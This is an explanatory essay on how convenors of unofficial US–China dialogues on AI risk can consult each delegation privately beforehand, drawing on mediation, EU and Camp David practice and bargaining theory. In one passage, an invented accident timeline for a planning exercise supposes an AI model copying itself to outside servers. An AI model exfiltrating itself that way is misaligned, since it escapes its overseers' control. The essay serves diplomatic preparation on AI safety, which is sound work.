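# Private consultations before unofficial talks on AI risk

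## What unofficial dialogue is, and what a private consultation before it is for

In unofficial dialogues on AI risk, experts, former officials and company staff from rival states or rival AI companies discuss the dangers of advanced AI without negotiating on anyone's behalf. Think tanks, universities and groups of scientists organise these meetings, usually behind closed doors. The convenor is the person or organisation that calls, prepares and chairs the meeting.

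Suppose a convenor has an American and a Chinese delegation arriving in a month to discuss how the two countries should warn each other of serious AI accidents. She has read both governments' public statements but does not know whether either side would accept a fixed deadline for a warning, or whether one of them would refuse to discuss an accident inside a named company. She can ask in front of both delegations, or she can ask each one privately beforehand. Mediators in labour and family disputes have held such private consultations for years, and researchers have some data on them. No public study isolates their effect in dialogues on AI, so anyone judging it has to reason from mediation and diplomacy.

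### Tracks, convenors and parties

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines Track I as talks between governments, Track 1.5 as talks that mix serving officials, attending in a personal capacity, with people from outside government, and Track II as talks with no serving officials. One example of Track I is the official AI dialogue with China that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A Track II workshop typically has 15 to 20 participants, according to Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) in *Track 2 Dialogues*. A Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 drew about 40, according to Feng (2026) in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, published in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

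People often call unofficial dialogue "Track Two diplomacy". According to an article in the magazine Canadian Government Executive, "diplomacy" is the wrong word because diplomats represent a state, while Track Two participants do not and should not try to. Organisers still like to invite people whom officials will listen to, often retired senior officials, which leads to what practitioners call the "autonomy dilemma". Well-connected participants can carry an idea into government but tend to think alike and repeat official positions, while independent participants think more freely but officials don't trust them enough to take up their ideas.

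Participants in an unofficial dialogue know the parties, perhaps very well, but are not the parties themselves, which are the states or labs whose interests are at stake. A convenor who wants to learn what China would accept can therefore get only an informed estimate from a retired Chinese official. The quality of such estimates may also differ between the Chinese and American sides. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than their American counterparts, which may limit what they can say and change how others interpret it.

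Dialogues also differ in who convenes them. Four scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023, and the non-profit FAR organised and facilitated it, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Other dialogues have a host from each country. An American non-profit and the China-U.S. Green Fund together convened the Beijing meeting that produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). With paired hosts there may be no impartial third party between the sides, although writers on conflict resolution usually assume one. Each host is closer to one delegation and may find it easier to get a frank answer from that delegation than from the other.

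Unofficial talks on AI risk exist partly because official talks get stuck. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that intergovernmental dialogue on AI tends to stall on sanctions and technology restrictions before it reaches the risks that both countries share. Unofficial participants can also say things that nobody has to defend afterwards. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR story from September 2026, that people speak more candidly in Track II and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a long-running Track II on AI and national security, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep total deniability about whatever comes out. He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions of a technical subject.

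Unofficial talks are not a substitute for official ones. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs Track II dialogues, told NPR that unofficial talks need some government support on both sides, and that they can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also a Washington think tank, argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official track matters because it brings Beijing's support. An official AI dialogue has existed since late 2026, which gives unofficial convenors somewhere to send their ideas but does not end their work.

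Companies, as well as states, matter to these talks. Edelman observed that no state has a monopoly on AI, since private companies built it with much help from academia. Labs, meaning the companies and institutes that develop the most advanced models, would also have to carry out many of the measures discussed at these meetings. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists several: testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, opening it to third-party audits, and having outside teams attack it to find its weaknesses. A government can promise these measures, but the labs know what carrying them out would require.

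Labs also have their own secrets and aims. Guest and Williams note that a developer might hesitate to let employees attend for fear that they would reveal what it has achieved internally. KPBS reported that when US AI companies pushed in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow frontier development, the idea was poorly received in China. A convenor who had consulted only the two governments would have missed one side of that disagreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that international industry consortia consider bringing Chinese companies into their existing dialogues or setting up separate tracks with them.

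### What counts as a private consultation

A private pre-meeting consultation is a confidential conversation between the convenor and one party before the parties meet. The convenor often speaks with the people who will attend, and sometimes with officials or managers who will not. The parties still talk to each other directly in the joint session that follows.

The nearest equivalent in mediation is the pre-mediation caucus. A caucus is any private meeting between a mediator and one party, and holding one before the mediation is not standard practice. *Pre-Mediation Caucuses May Improve Mediation Efficiency* (Elkind, 2018) describes the usual American sequence, in which the mediator telephones each side's lawyer, may receive a written brief, opens with everyone together and only then meets the sides separately. Convenors of AI dialogues have had little prompting to hold separate meetings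 first. The summary of best practices that Guest and colleagues wrote for them covers neutral funding, neutral venues, translators and glossaries, but not separate meetings with each side.

Several other practices resemble a private consultation. A caucus *during* a meeting comes after each side has heard the other, so what the mediator learns is already a reaction. In shuttle mediation, the go-between carries offers back and forth and the parties may never meet, so the private talks are the negotiation itself. In a government back channel, officials talk to the other side under instructions from their capitals. (USIP applies "back channel" loosely to Track 1.5 and Track II, but the article in Canadian Government Executive strictly distinguishes them.) The distinction can be unclear in practice. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on the US National Security Council, told NPR that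 her side used Track II dialogues to float ideas for resuming US-China military talks, which had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. She said her side then took those ideas back into formal channels. This still differed from a private consultation, because one party was testing ideas on another, with no convenor asking questions in confidence.

Delegations also prepare on their own. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that the American team met Pentagon officials from policy and emerging-technology offices before a Track II meeting in Thailand in May 2024. Such a meeting doesn't fit the definition of a private consultation, because a convenor outside the delegation learns nothing from it unless somebody tells her. Agenda talks between two co-hosts don't fit it either, because both sides are present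 and neither can say anything it wants to keep from the other.

A confidential survey asking participants which proposals they could support does not, on its own, meet the definition of a private consultation. It reaches each participant separately and privately before the meeting, but it is not a conversation. The convenor cannot ask what a "no" means, and the respondent cannot find out what a proposal would involve or test whether the convenor is worth trusting. The survey becomes part of a consultation if the convenor calls each side afterwards to go through the answers.

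A dinner with one delegation the night before the talks can count as a private consultation. It meets the definition if the convenor asks what the delegation hopes for and fears, and promises to keep the answers confidential. The definition doesn't require a minimum notice or an equal number of meetings with each side. If the evening is only toasts and small talk, it is hospitality. Even a dinner that meets the definition is a poor example of a consultation, because by then nobody can redraft the agenda or check a point with a ministry, and the other delegation, if it had no such dinner, may wonder what was said.

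### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Convenors consult for different reasons, and a conversation that serves one of them may do nothing for another.

One aim of a private consultation is to build trust in the convenor. Billikopf-Encina (2002), in *Contributions of Caucusing and Pre-Caucusing to Mediation*, argues that a mediator should meet each party before any joint session, because people who have been able to vent and be heard arrive less defensive. On this view, the convenor does not need to get any information from the consultation. Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, made a similar point about AI to NPR, saying that both sides need confidence that the meeting is a safe place to talk.

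A second aim is to align the agenda, since each side arrives with its own idea of what the meeting is about. According to NPR, the Americans are concerned with cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control over AI, and the Chinese with regime stability and self-reliance in hardware. Ryan Hass, another former US official, blamed this sort of mismatch for the poor result of the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China. Differences in vocabulary can cause as much trouble. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, told DefenseScoop that the two sides in his Track II talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in writing. A convenor could catch some of these differences by asking each side privately what it means by its terms, without needing to learn anything secret. Sage Mediation lists other matters for the same stage, such as who will attend,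 whether they have enough authority, and whether one side needs private sessions before it is ready to meet the other.

The most ambitious aim is to learn a party's acceptance limit, which is the least favourable set of terms it would still prefer to no agreement. Negotiation theorists call this the reservation point. The zone of agreement is the set of terms within every party's limit.

Suppose the only open point between the two delegations discussing accident warnings is how many days a country may take before it must warn the other. Country A wants to hear quickly. It publicly asks for one day but would accept up to seven; beyond that, it would rather rely on its own intelligence and sign nothing. Country B wants time to investigate. It publicly asks for thirty days but would accept as few as three. Let *a* be the longest delay A would accept and *b* the shortest B would accept. Both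 would accept any delay from *b* to *a*, so a zone of agreement exists whenever *b* ≤ *a*. Here it runs from three days to seven, although the public positions are twenty-nine days apart. If B's true minimum were ten days, the zone would be empty, and no chair, however skilled, could produce a deal on this point alone.

The convenor needs both numbers, because she cannot tell whether a deal is possible if she knows only that A would accept seven days. Once she knows both, she can suggest five without saying why. The numbers can also change. If A lost the intelligence source it was counting on, having no agreement would be worse for A, and its limit might rise to ten days. A might also accept more days if B offered something else in exchange, such as a named official on call at all hours. In a real negotiation, then, a party's limit depends on the whole package of terms rather than on one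 number.

All this fits awkwardly with Track II. Joseph Montville, the American diplomat who coined the term, defined it, in a Princeton University report's summary, as a way of exploring solutions without formal negotiation or bargaining for advantage. Guest and colleagues likewise advise convenors of AI safety dialogues to encourage collaborative truth-seeking and to avoid framing the event as a negotiation. Asking "what is the least you would take?" frames it that way. A convenor may do better to ask what a government would find impossible to defend, or which proposals are not worth discussing. Kennedy's account suggests that participants do learn the other side's red lines in these meetings, so it is possible to get this information. But they may not give it honestly, since a party that expects its answer to shape the proposal has a reason to shade it.

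*Caucus with Care* (Swaab and Brett, 2007) gives the best empirical reason for keeping the aims separate. In its study of 1,381 Dutch labour and family mediations, private meetings beforehand worked best when the mediator used them to build trust. When mediators used them to push parties towards a settlement proposal, conflict afterwards was higher and settlement no more likely. The finding about pushing does not quite apply to a convenor who only asks and listens, but the good results for trust-building meetings are not evidence that probing for limits helps.

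### What "better" could mean

The claim that a consultation improves a dialogue is vague unless it specifies what improves. Participants might say what they think instead of reciting positions, or come up with options that neither side brought with it. They might reach an agreement, from a joint statement to a draft text. A government or lab might also act on the results. Researchers call the movement of results from a dialogue into policy "transfer". *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (Cuhadar, 2009) traces it through four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem.

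Success on one measure can reduce success on another. The 2025 dialogue on the digital economy ended with a published consensus, which counts as agreement, but Sacks values not having to produce one, which helps candour. A convenor who has learned both sides' limits may steer them quickly to terms both can accept, and so cut short the open discussion in which somebody would have thought of something better. Not all dialogues aim at terms. Fisher and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 USIP-funded projects, of which over 30 percent aimed at concrete outcomes and more than half at relationships.

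Convenors are often vague about which result they want. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, complained that most problem-solving workshops leave their goals undefined or state them only in the most general terms. He separated changes in the people who attend from changes in the conflict outside, and evidence that attendees have changed does not show that the conflict has. He also warned that practitioners have motives and habits of mind that lead them to overestimate their impact. That warning applies to the most impressive claim in the AI field. Shanahan told NPR that the 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese leaders, that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, was possible only because of years of quiet Track II dialogue. He may be right, but he took part in the dialogue and is judging his own work, and no one can test what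 would have happened without it.

The chain of influence is even longer for a consultation held before the dialogue. The consultation has to change the meeting, the meeting has to change the participants, and the participants have to persuade a ministry or a board. Effects on candour, which come early in the chain, are the most likely to be real but also the hardest for an outsider to check, because the talks are private. Adoption by a ministry or board leaves more of a public trace, but by then many other causes have also affected the decision.

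## How separate consultations are run in diplomacy

Diplomats and scholars have consulted parties separately for decades, for different purposes. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, met Israelis and Palestinians separately to prepare them for an unusual kind of conversation. The chair of an EU summit does it to learn how far each government will compromise. American mediators did it at Camp David in 1978 to collect objections to a draft. A convenor of AI talks could borrow from any of them, but she would have to decide early whether she is willing to propose terms herself. Kelman refused to, while the others mainly did that.

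### Kelman's pre-workshop sessions

Kelman learned the basic method from John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who invited him to help run a workshop on the Cyprus conflict in 1966. Burton brought together senior people from each side, outside their official roles, to analyse the conflict in private with a panel of social scientists. Kelman first applied this method to the Middle East in 1971, when he and Stephen Cohen held a pilot workshop as part of a graduate seminar they taught, according to the Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*.

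Kelman, in *Interaktive Problemlösung*, describes the format he settled on. Each side sent three to six people, typically members of parliament, party figures, former officers and officials, journalists and academics. Few of them held high office at the time. Two to four facilitators, whom Kelman calls the third party, ran the workshop. They spent four to five hours with each side alone before the two sides met for two and a half days. Until 1990, every workshop was a single event with its own group. That year, Kelman and Nadim Rouhana started a series in which the same influential Israelis and Palestinians met regularly for three years.

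The separate session served partly to brief participants on how the workshop would run, according to *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* (Demirdöğen, 2011). They needed the briefing because Kelman's ground rules differ from those of an ordinary political debate. *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Winkler, 2013) lists seven rules. Nobody may attribute a remark to a participant outside the room, and nobody takes minutes. Participants speak to each other rather than to an outside audience, and they analyse the conflict instead of assigning blame. They treat it as a problem that both sides share. Nobody expects them to reach an agreement. The two sides have equal standing in the room, whatever their power outside it, and the third party only facilitates. Participants who have spent years defending a national position in public may need time to get used to these rules.

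Winkler writes that the session also let each side voice its concerns and get a feeling for how creative it could be in looking for a solution. Demirdöğen adds that the sessions built familiarity between the parties, but the parties were in different rooms, so the sessions more plausibly built familiarity within each team and with the facilitators. That would still have been useful. Winkler notes that participants usually don't trust each other at the start but can trust the third party.

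None of this involves asking a party for its acceptance limit. In the joint workshop, too, the participants began with needs and fears and turned to possible solutions only later. *Toward Innovative Solutions*, a text on workshop methods, describes a much more direct exercise in which each team goes to a separate room for twenty minutes and lists at least five major concessions it could live with, then at least five minimal demands. But this is a role-play in the middle of a workshop, on one well-known issue, and everyone knows it is an exercise. If a convenor opened a first private meeting that way, the delegation would reasonably conclude that bargaining had started.

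Kelman's facilitators did not share their own opinions, propose solutions, give advice or judge the ideas that came up. *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976) describes three ways they could still influence the discussion: offering a piece of theory, commenting on the content, and commenting on how the participants were treating each other. The confidentiality rule covers what leaves the workshop, but none of the seven rules covers what a facilitator may carry from one side's separate session into the other's. This matters less when the session is about concerns and procedure, but a convenor who means to ask about limits has to settle what she may pass on before she asks anything.

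Demirdöğen credits the workshops with laying groundwork for the 1993 Oslo Agreement between Israel and the Palestinians, partly because they produced people who were ready to negotiate. Rouhana, who ran workshops with Kelman, is more critical of the field as a whole. He complained that published descriptions don't make clear what tools the third party uses, how directive it is, what agenda it prepares, or even what it invites participants to do. Practitioners working within the same framework also emphasise different things. Rouhana and Kelman concentrated on political issues between the two societies, while two of their colleagues stressed personal experience and the expression of emotion.

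As a remedy, he proposed that practitioners break the workshop into its separate activities, describe each in enough detail for somebody else to repeat it, and state which change in the participants it is meant to produce and why. Otherwise, he warned, neither policymakers nor universities would take the work seriously.

The pre-workshop session was always combined with hand-picked participants, an academic venue, strict rules and experienced facilitators, so we can learn little from a successful workshop about what the session contributed. Organizers could test this by running some workshops without the session, or with its briefing but no airing of concerns. The results would be noisy, because there are so few workshops and their participants differ so much. Practitioners could at least write down beforehand what they expect the session to change, and then check whether it did.

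### What chairs learn in confessionals

Chairs of official negotiations ask blunter questions. In what EU diplomats call a "confessional", the chair meets one delegation privately to hear what it needs and what it cannot accept. The chair sees the delegations in turn, with few people in the room, and then writes a compromise. Chairs of trade and climate negotiations work similarly, and sometimes their drafts go well beyond what the delegations have agreed. When the Uruguay Round of trade talks stalled in 1991, Arthur Dunkel, who headed the world trade body of the time, issued a complete draft agreement in which he and the chairs of the negotiating groups had filled the remaining gaps on their own judgement. Governments complained about parts of it, but it became the basis of the deal they signed in 1994.

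The political scientist Jonas Tallberg has given the fullest explanation of why this makes a chair powerful, in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* (2006) and in a later comparison of chairs in several international bodies. In his account, each delegation hides how far it would go because it fears that the others would otherwise hold out for exactly that. If they all do this, they can miss terms that everyone would have accepted, so they benefit from having somebody who can see all their limits. They also confide more readily in the chair than in one another, since the chair's task is to get an agreement and they expect it to keep what they say private.

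In this account, the chair's power comes from information and control over procedure. The chair decides when to meet, which text the delegations discuss, when to break off and when to declare that they have agreed. The chair needs both, because a delegate without procedural control might know which compromise would pass but have no way to get the delegations to discuss it, while a chair without information would have to guess which compromise to propose.

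Tallberg's theory also implies that a chair who knows both sides' limits can use that knowledge to favour one side as well as to rescue a deal. In the accident-warning example, both countries could accept any delay from three days to seven, but A would prefer three and B would prefer seven. A chair who sympathises with A can propose three days and truthfully tell both delegations that they can each live with it. B has no way to find out that A would have accepted seven.

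EU governments have accused chairs of doing this. France held the presidency at the Nice summit in December 2000 and heard each government privately on how many votes it should have in the enlarged union. Smaller members complained that the French proposals favoured large ones. France ended up with the same number of votes as Germany, which had over twenty million more people. France had openly insisted on parity with Germany all along, so this doesn't prove that it misused what it heard, but it does show why delegations worry about a chair with interests of its own. The EU's rotating presidency offers some protection, because a government that exploits its turn will later have to negotiate under other chairs.

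The convenor of an unofficial dialogue on AI has much less power to broker agreement than an EU presidency. She controls the agenda, but no text she writes binds anyone, no summit deadline forces participants to choose, and they can only estimate their governments' limits. The risk of tilting is almost as great, particularly with paired hosts, since each would tend to draft in favour of the delegation it knows better.

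### The single text at Camp David

A go-between can also learn people's limits by showing them a draft and asking what is wrong with it. The best-known case is the September 1978 meeting at Camp David, where US President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin. Carter described the meeting in his memoir *Keeping Faith* (1982), and William Quandt, who attended as a member of the White House staff, described it in *Camp David* (1986).

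Carter stopped bringing the two leaders together to negotiate after three joint sessions went badly. Instead, his team wrote an American draft and took it to the Israelis on the sixth day. They revised it after hearing the Israelis' objections and gave the new version to the Egyptians the next day. Then they repeated the process. Carter himself wrote the first version of the agreement on the Sinai, the Egyptian territory that Israel had occupied since 1967. Later he worked through the wording with one trusted legal adviser from each delegation. The process took thirteen days and some 23 drafts, according to Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981).

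Fisher and Ury explain why this can work when ordinary bargaining does not. In ordinary bargaining, each side has its own text, and every change to it is a concession. When there is a single text and it belongs to the mediator, nobody has to concede anything. The parties only criticise the text, which people are usually happy to do. The mediator asks for a decision once, at the end, when each side can see everything it would get in return for agreeing.

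The mediator also learns a lot from criticism. Suppose our convenor's draft gives a country five days to send a warning and requires it to name the company involved. Country B's delegation spends an hour attacking the naming requirement and never mentions the deadline. She has learned that the deadline is probably acceptable to B and the naming requirement probably isn't, without asking B to state its limit on either. Silence is weaker evidence than a statement, since the delegation may be saving its objection for later, which is one reason to consult each delegation more than once.

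Camp David also shows what can go wrong in separate talks. Near the start, Sadat gave Carter a private note listing concessions he was prepared to make. This helped Carter see a possible deal, but it put Sadat at a disadvantage, because a mediator who knows that only one side has room to move will be tempted to press that side. On the last night, Carter met the Israelis without the Egyptians. He left believing that Begin had promised to build no new settlements in the West Bank while talks on Palestinian self-government continued. Begin maintained that he had promised a three-month freeze, and the two men never settled the disagreement.

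Besides a good procedure, Carter had American aid to offer, and the United States agreed to help Israel build new airbases to replace those it would lose in the Sinai. A think tank has no such inducements. If the single text worked at Camp David because American money supported the final draft, a convenor who copies only the drafting method should expect less from it.

### Copenhagen and Paris

The UN climate conferences in Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015 are often compared to teach how a host should consult. Both hosts talked to governments privately beforehand, but only the Paris conference adopted an agreement.

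Before Copenhagen, the Danish government drafted an agreement and showed it to a few governments. *The Guardian* published a version on the second day of the conference. Many developing countries objected that it would weaken the existing division of duties between rich and poor countries, and they objected at least as strongly to having been left out. Denmark never formally proposed the draft. In the final hours, around thirty leaders and ministers negotiated a short accord, but several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, refused to accept it, so the conference could only "take note" of it.

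The French hosts of the Paris conference consulted far more widely. Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister, and Laurence Tubiana, the chief French climate negotiator, spent much of 2015 meeting governments from every bloc. At the conference, they held confessionals and asked ministers from other countries to lead consultations on the hardest issues. They worked from a text that the countries had negotiated themselves, and they released each new version to everyone at the same time. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December.

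It is hard to tell how much inclusive consultation contributed to the agreement in Paris, because much else had changed since Copenhagen. The Paris Agreement let each country set its own emissions target, and more than 180 had announced one before the conference opened. China and the United States had jointly announced their targets a year earlier. Renewable energy had become much cheaper. The Danish government was divided over how to run its conference and replaced the chair halfway through, while the French government was united and kept the same chair throughout. In Paris the heads of government came at the start to show their support, whereas in Copenhagen they arrived at the end, when the text was still unfinished. The French were also able to learn from what had happened in Copenhagen.

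The 2010 conference in Cancún is a fairer comparison, because it took place only a year after Copenhagen and the countries' interests had changed little. Kai Monheim compares the two in *How Effective Negotiation Management Promotes Multilateral Cooperation* (2014) and gives much of the credit for Cancún's agreement to the Mexican hosts' open consultations. But expectations were also lower at Cancún, and the negotiators could build on the Copenhagen accord. I would draw a narrower lesson than the textbooks do, which is that when a host drafts with only some of the parties, the others may reject the draft because they were left out, even if they could have accepted its content. A dialogue between two delegations runs the same risk if the convenor works on a text with one of them first and the other finds out.

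### Preparing talks on AI accident warnings

The convenor expecting an American and a Chinese delegation in a month can combine these methods. She can meet each delegation separately for half a day, as Kelman did. In those meetings she can ask about the delegation's limits, as in the confessional, and ask for objections, as at Camp David.

In the first week she sends both delegations the same one-page note. It states the purpose of the talks, who will attend and a rule missing from Kelman's seven, that she will repeat nothing from a private meeting to the other side unless the delegation she met has approved the wording. She then meets each delegation for half a day, on consecutive days if she can, with one colleague and no recording. If the dialogue has two hosts, the same two people, one from each host, should attend both meetings. The delegations will be a little less frank with a stranger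 in the room, but both hosts will hear from both sides.

She spends the second week writing a short draft while the delegates check points with people at home. In the third week she meets each delegation again for two hours, shows both the same draft, and asks only what is wrong with it. A few days before the joint session she calls both delegations, reads out the sentences she would like to use, and strikes any they object to.

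The questions for the first meeting need the most care, and mediators' training materials can help with them. MWI's *Advanced Dispute Resolution Training Manual* (2021) contains sample questions about obstacles, such as "What's your worry about settling this today?", and about safeguards that might ease a lack of trust. It also includes a question about how the person would advise a colleague with the same problem, which lets people speak frankly without speaking for themselves. In talks on accident warnings, the convenor might ask both delegations the following.

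| Question | What the answer can tell her |
|---|---|
| Think of a serious technical accident that your country had to explain abroad. What happened in the first week? | How long officials really need before they can tell anyone |
| What would somebody have to know before sending a first warning, and who would have to approve it? | Whether a short early notice is possible even if a full report is not |
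| What could you do with a warning that reached you after two days? After a week? After a month? | The point at which a warning stops being worth having |
| If there were no arrangement at all, how would you hear about an accident in the other country? | How good the alternative to an agreement is, which is what sets the limit |
| Which accidents could your side never report, however much time it had? | Subjects to leave out, such as military systems or named companies |
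| What would happen to the person who sent a warning that turned out to be a false alarm? | Fears that a change of wording might remove |
| What would the other side have to do to make an early warning easier for you to defend? | Possible trades |
| If a colleague were drafting a proposal for these talks, what would you tell them not to bother with? | Ideas that are already dead |

The convenor does not directly ask for the least the delegation would accept, but she can come close to it by combining the answers to several of these questions. For example, B's delegates might recall an industrial accident in which the ministry needed three days to establish what had happened. A's delegates might think a warning would be useful for about a week, after which their own intelligence services would know anyway. The convenor would then have rough estimates of both limits, three days and seven. An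 experienced delegate will see the purpose of the third question and may shade the answer, so the convenor should compare it with the answers to the first and fourth.

She then has to decide what to do with the two numbers in the joint session. If she puts "five days" in the draft, B's delegates, who know that she has talked to A, may infer that A would accept at least five. If she includes a number at all, it is safer to offer several, such as two, five and ten days, with some outside the zone of agreement.

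She could also follow Kelman and let the delegates find the overlap themselves. She brings a timeline of an invented accident. On day one, engineers notice that a model has been copying itself to outside servers. On day three they know how it got out, and on day nine they know how far it spread. She asks both delegations to mark when they would want to hear from the other country and when they could share information with it. If her estimates are right, the marks will overlap between day three and day seven, and she won't have to reveal what anyone told her in private. She also brings a list of terms that the two sides use differently, starting with "accident", and an agenda that omits ideas that have already been ruled out. She shows the draft only if both delegations ask for it.

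The private answers are just as useful when they suggest no overlap. If B's delegates had told her that their ministry needs ten days, she would know that the delegates could argue about the deadline for two and a half days without agreeing. Her second question could reveal that the ministry needs ten days to explain an accident but only three to confirm that one has happened. She would then open the joint session by asking what a first warning has to contain, and raise the number of days only after the delegates had answered.

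## Why parties misstate what they would accept, and what a go-between can change

If B's delegates tell the convenor privately that their ministry needs ten days, she has to decide whether to believe them. B may need ten days. Or it may be able to manage three, and its delegates may say ten because B prefers it and they know she is about to write a proposal.

Economists and political scientists have modelled this problem mathematically, and they disagree about whether a go-between helps. Their answers depend mostly on what the parties are hiding and where the go-between gets her information.

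In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that because war is costly, there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach it. First, each side has private information about its capabilities and resolve, and can get better terms by misrepresenting it. Second, a side may be unable to commit itself to a bargain that it would later profit from breaking.

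A private consultation can help only with misrepresentation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to states racing to build superintelligent AI and puts more weight on the commitment problem. If that is right, a convenor who got honest answers from both governments would still face the larger problem, because neither could prove that it would keep its word once it was ahead.

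### Exaggerating to the convenor

Suppose the convenor of the accident-warning talks asks each country what delay it would accept and proposes the midpoint between their limits. If both are honest, A says at most seven days, B says at least three, and she proposes five. But B would like a longer delay, and if it says five while A stays honest, she proposes six. A would like a shorter one, and can bring the proposal down to four by saying five while B stays honest. If both exaggerate further, with A saying four and B saying six, she concludes that no agreement is possible and moves on to another subject, even though both countries would have accepted anything from three to seven days.

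Meeting in private protects B somewhat, since A cannot hold out for B's limit if only the convenor hears it. But B still wants a longer delay, so it has a reason to exaggerate as long as its answer affects the proposal. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) makes the same point about threats. If a mediator believes what a party tells her, and the other side believes the mediator, then every party has a reason to tell her that it will fight unless it gets a concession, and she would have to discount all such statements.

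The convenor could remove the temptation to exaggerate by ignoring the answers when she writes her proposal, but then she has no reason to ask. She needs a rule that makes some use of the answers without rewarding exaggeration. Economists have worked out how well the best such rule can perform.

### How much agreement exaggeration costs

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller and a buyer who each know only what an object is worth to them. The same mathematics applies when one country makes a commitment in return for compensation.

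Suppose country B is considering whether to keep an official on call at all hours to send warnings. This would cost B an amount *c* and be worth *v* to country A, which could compensate B with money or with a concession on another subject. Each country knows its own number, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An agreement is worthwhile whenever *v* is greater than *c*, which happens in half of all cases. In those cases *v* exceeds *c* by 1/3 on average, so the possible gain, averaged over all cases, is 1/6.

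No voluntary scheme can capture all of that gain without outside money, because it must reward both parties for being honest. Suppose B's true cost is 0.40. If B claimed a cost of 0.41, it would receive whatever a country with that cost would receive, but bear 0.01 less whenever there was an agreement. To keep B honest, the scheme must therefore leave it better off than a country with a cost of 0.41, by 0.01 times the chance of agreement. The same holds for 0.41 against 0.42, and so on up to 1. Adding up these steps and averaging over all the costs B might have gives a reward for honesty of *c* for each agreement reached. By the same reasoning, A needs a reward of 1 − *v*, because it could pretend to value the commitment less than it does.

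Together the rewards total 1 − (*v* − *c*) per agreement, and they can come only from the gain the agreement produces, *v* − *c*. The average gain must therefore be at least as large as the average total reward, so *v* − *c* must average at least 1/2 over all the agreements the countries reach. If they agreed in every worthwhile case, it would average only 1/3.

The scheme therefore has to give up some worthwhile agreements, and it loses least by giving up those with the smallest gains. If the countries agree only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least *k*, the average gain per agreement is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, because the gains range from *k* to 1 and smaller ones are more common. This average equals 1/2 when *k* is 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite arrive at the same threshold.

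With a threshold of 1/4, the countries agree in 9/32 of all cases instead of 16/32. The average gain per agreement is 1/2, so their expected gain is 9/64, which is 27/32 of the possible 1/6. They miss almost half of the worthwhile agreements, but the ones they miss are worth little.

An outsider could make up the difference with money. To get agreement in every worthwhile case, the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, which is as much as the whole gain from agreeing. The United States may have done something like this with aid at Camp David, but a think tank cannot.

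A go-between cannot beat this limit by meeting the parties several times or carrying offers between them, because the argument doesn't depend on the procedure. For any procedure, one can imagine a go-between who asks both countries for their numbers in confidence, works out how countries with those numbers would have behaved in that procedure, and announces the result. A country that wanted to lie to her would also have wanted to behave differently in the original procedure. Any outcome the parties could reach by bargaining can therefore also be reached through a scheme in which neither country gains by lying, and the limit applies to all such schemes.

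The countries can even reach the limit without a go-between. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in which the two sides submit sealed offers. If A offers at least as much as B asks for, they agree on the midpoint; otherwise there is no deal. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, B asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and A offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

Suppose the commitment costs B 0.30 and is worth 0.60 to A. B asks for 0.45, 50% more than its true cost, and A offers about 0.48. They settle at about 0.47, and both gain. If the commitment were worth only 0.50 to A, A would offer about 0.42, and they would miss a deal that would have gained them 0.20 jointly. In general, both sides exaggerate by predictable amounts, and A's offer meets B's demand only when the value to A (*v*) exceeds the cost to B (*c*) by at least 1/4, so sealed offers do as well as the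 best possible go-between.

A go-between could get honest answers by applying the same threshold herself. If B told her 0.30 and A told her 0.50, she would have to announce no deal, even though she knew both countries would have accepted compensation of 0.40. If she gave in and proposed 0.40, countries in later talks would expect her to do it again and would distort their answers.

The sealed-offer game has other equilibria, including one in which the parties never agree. If B always asks for 1 and A always offers nothing, neither can do better by changing only its own offer. Without needing to know either side's limits, a convenor could help them avoid this by explaining the procedure and persuading each side that the other will make a serious offer.

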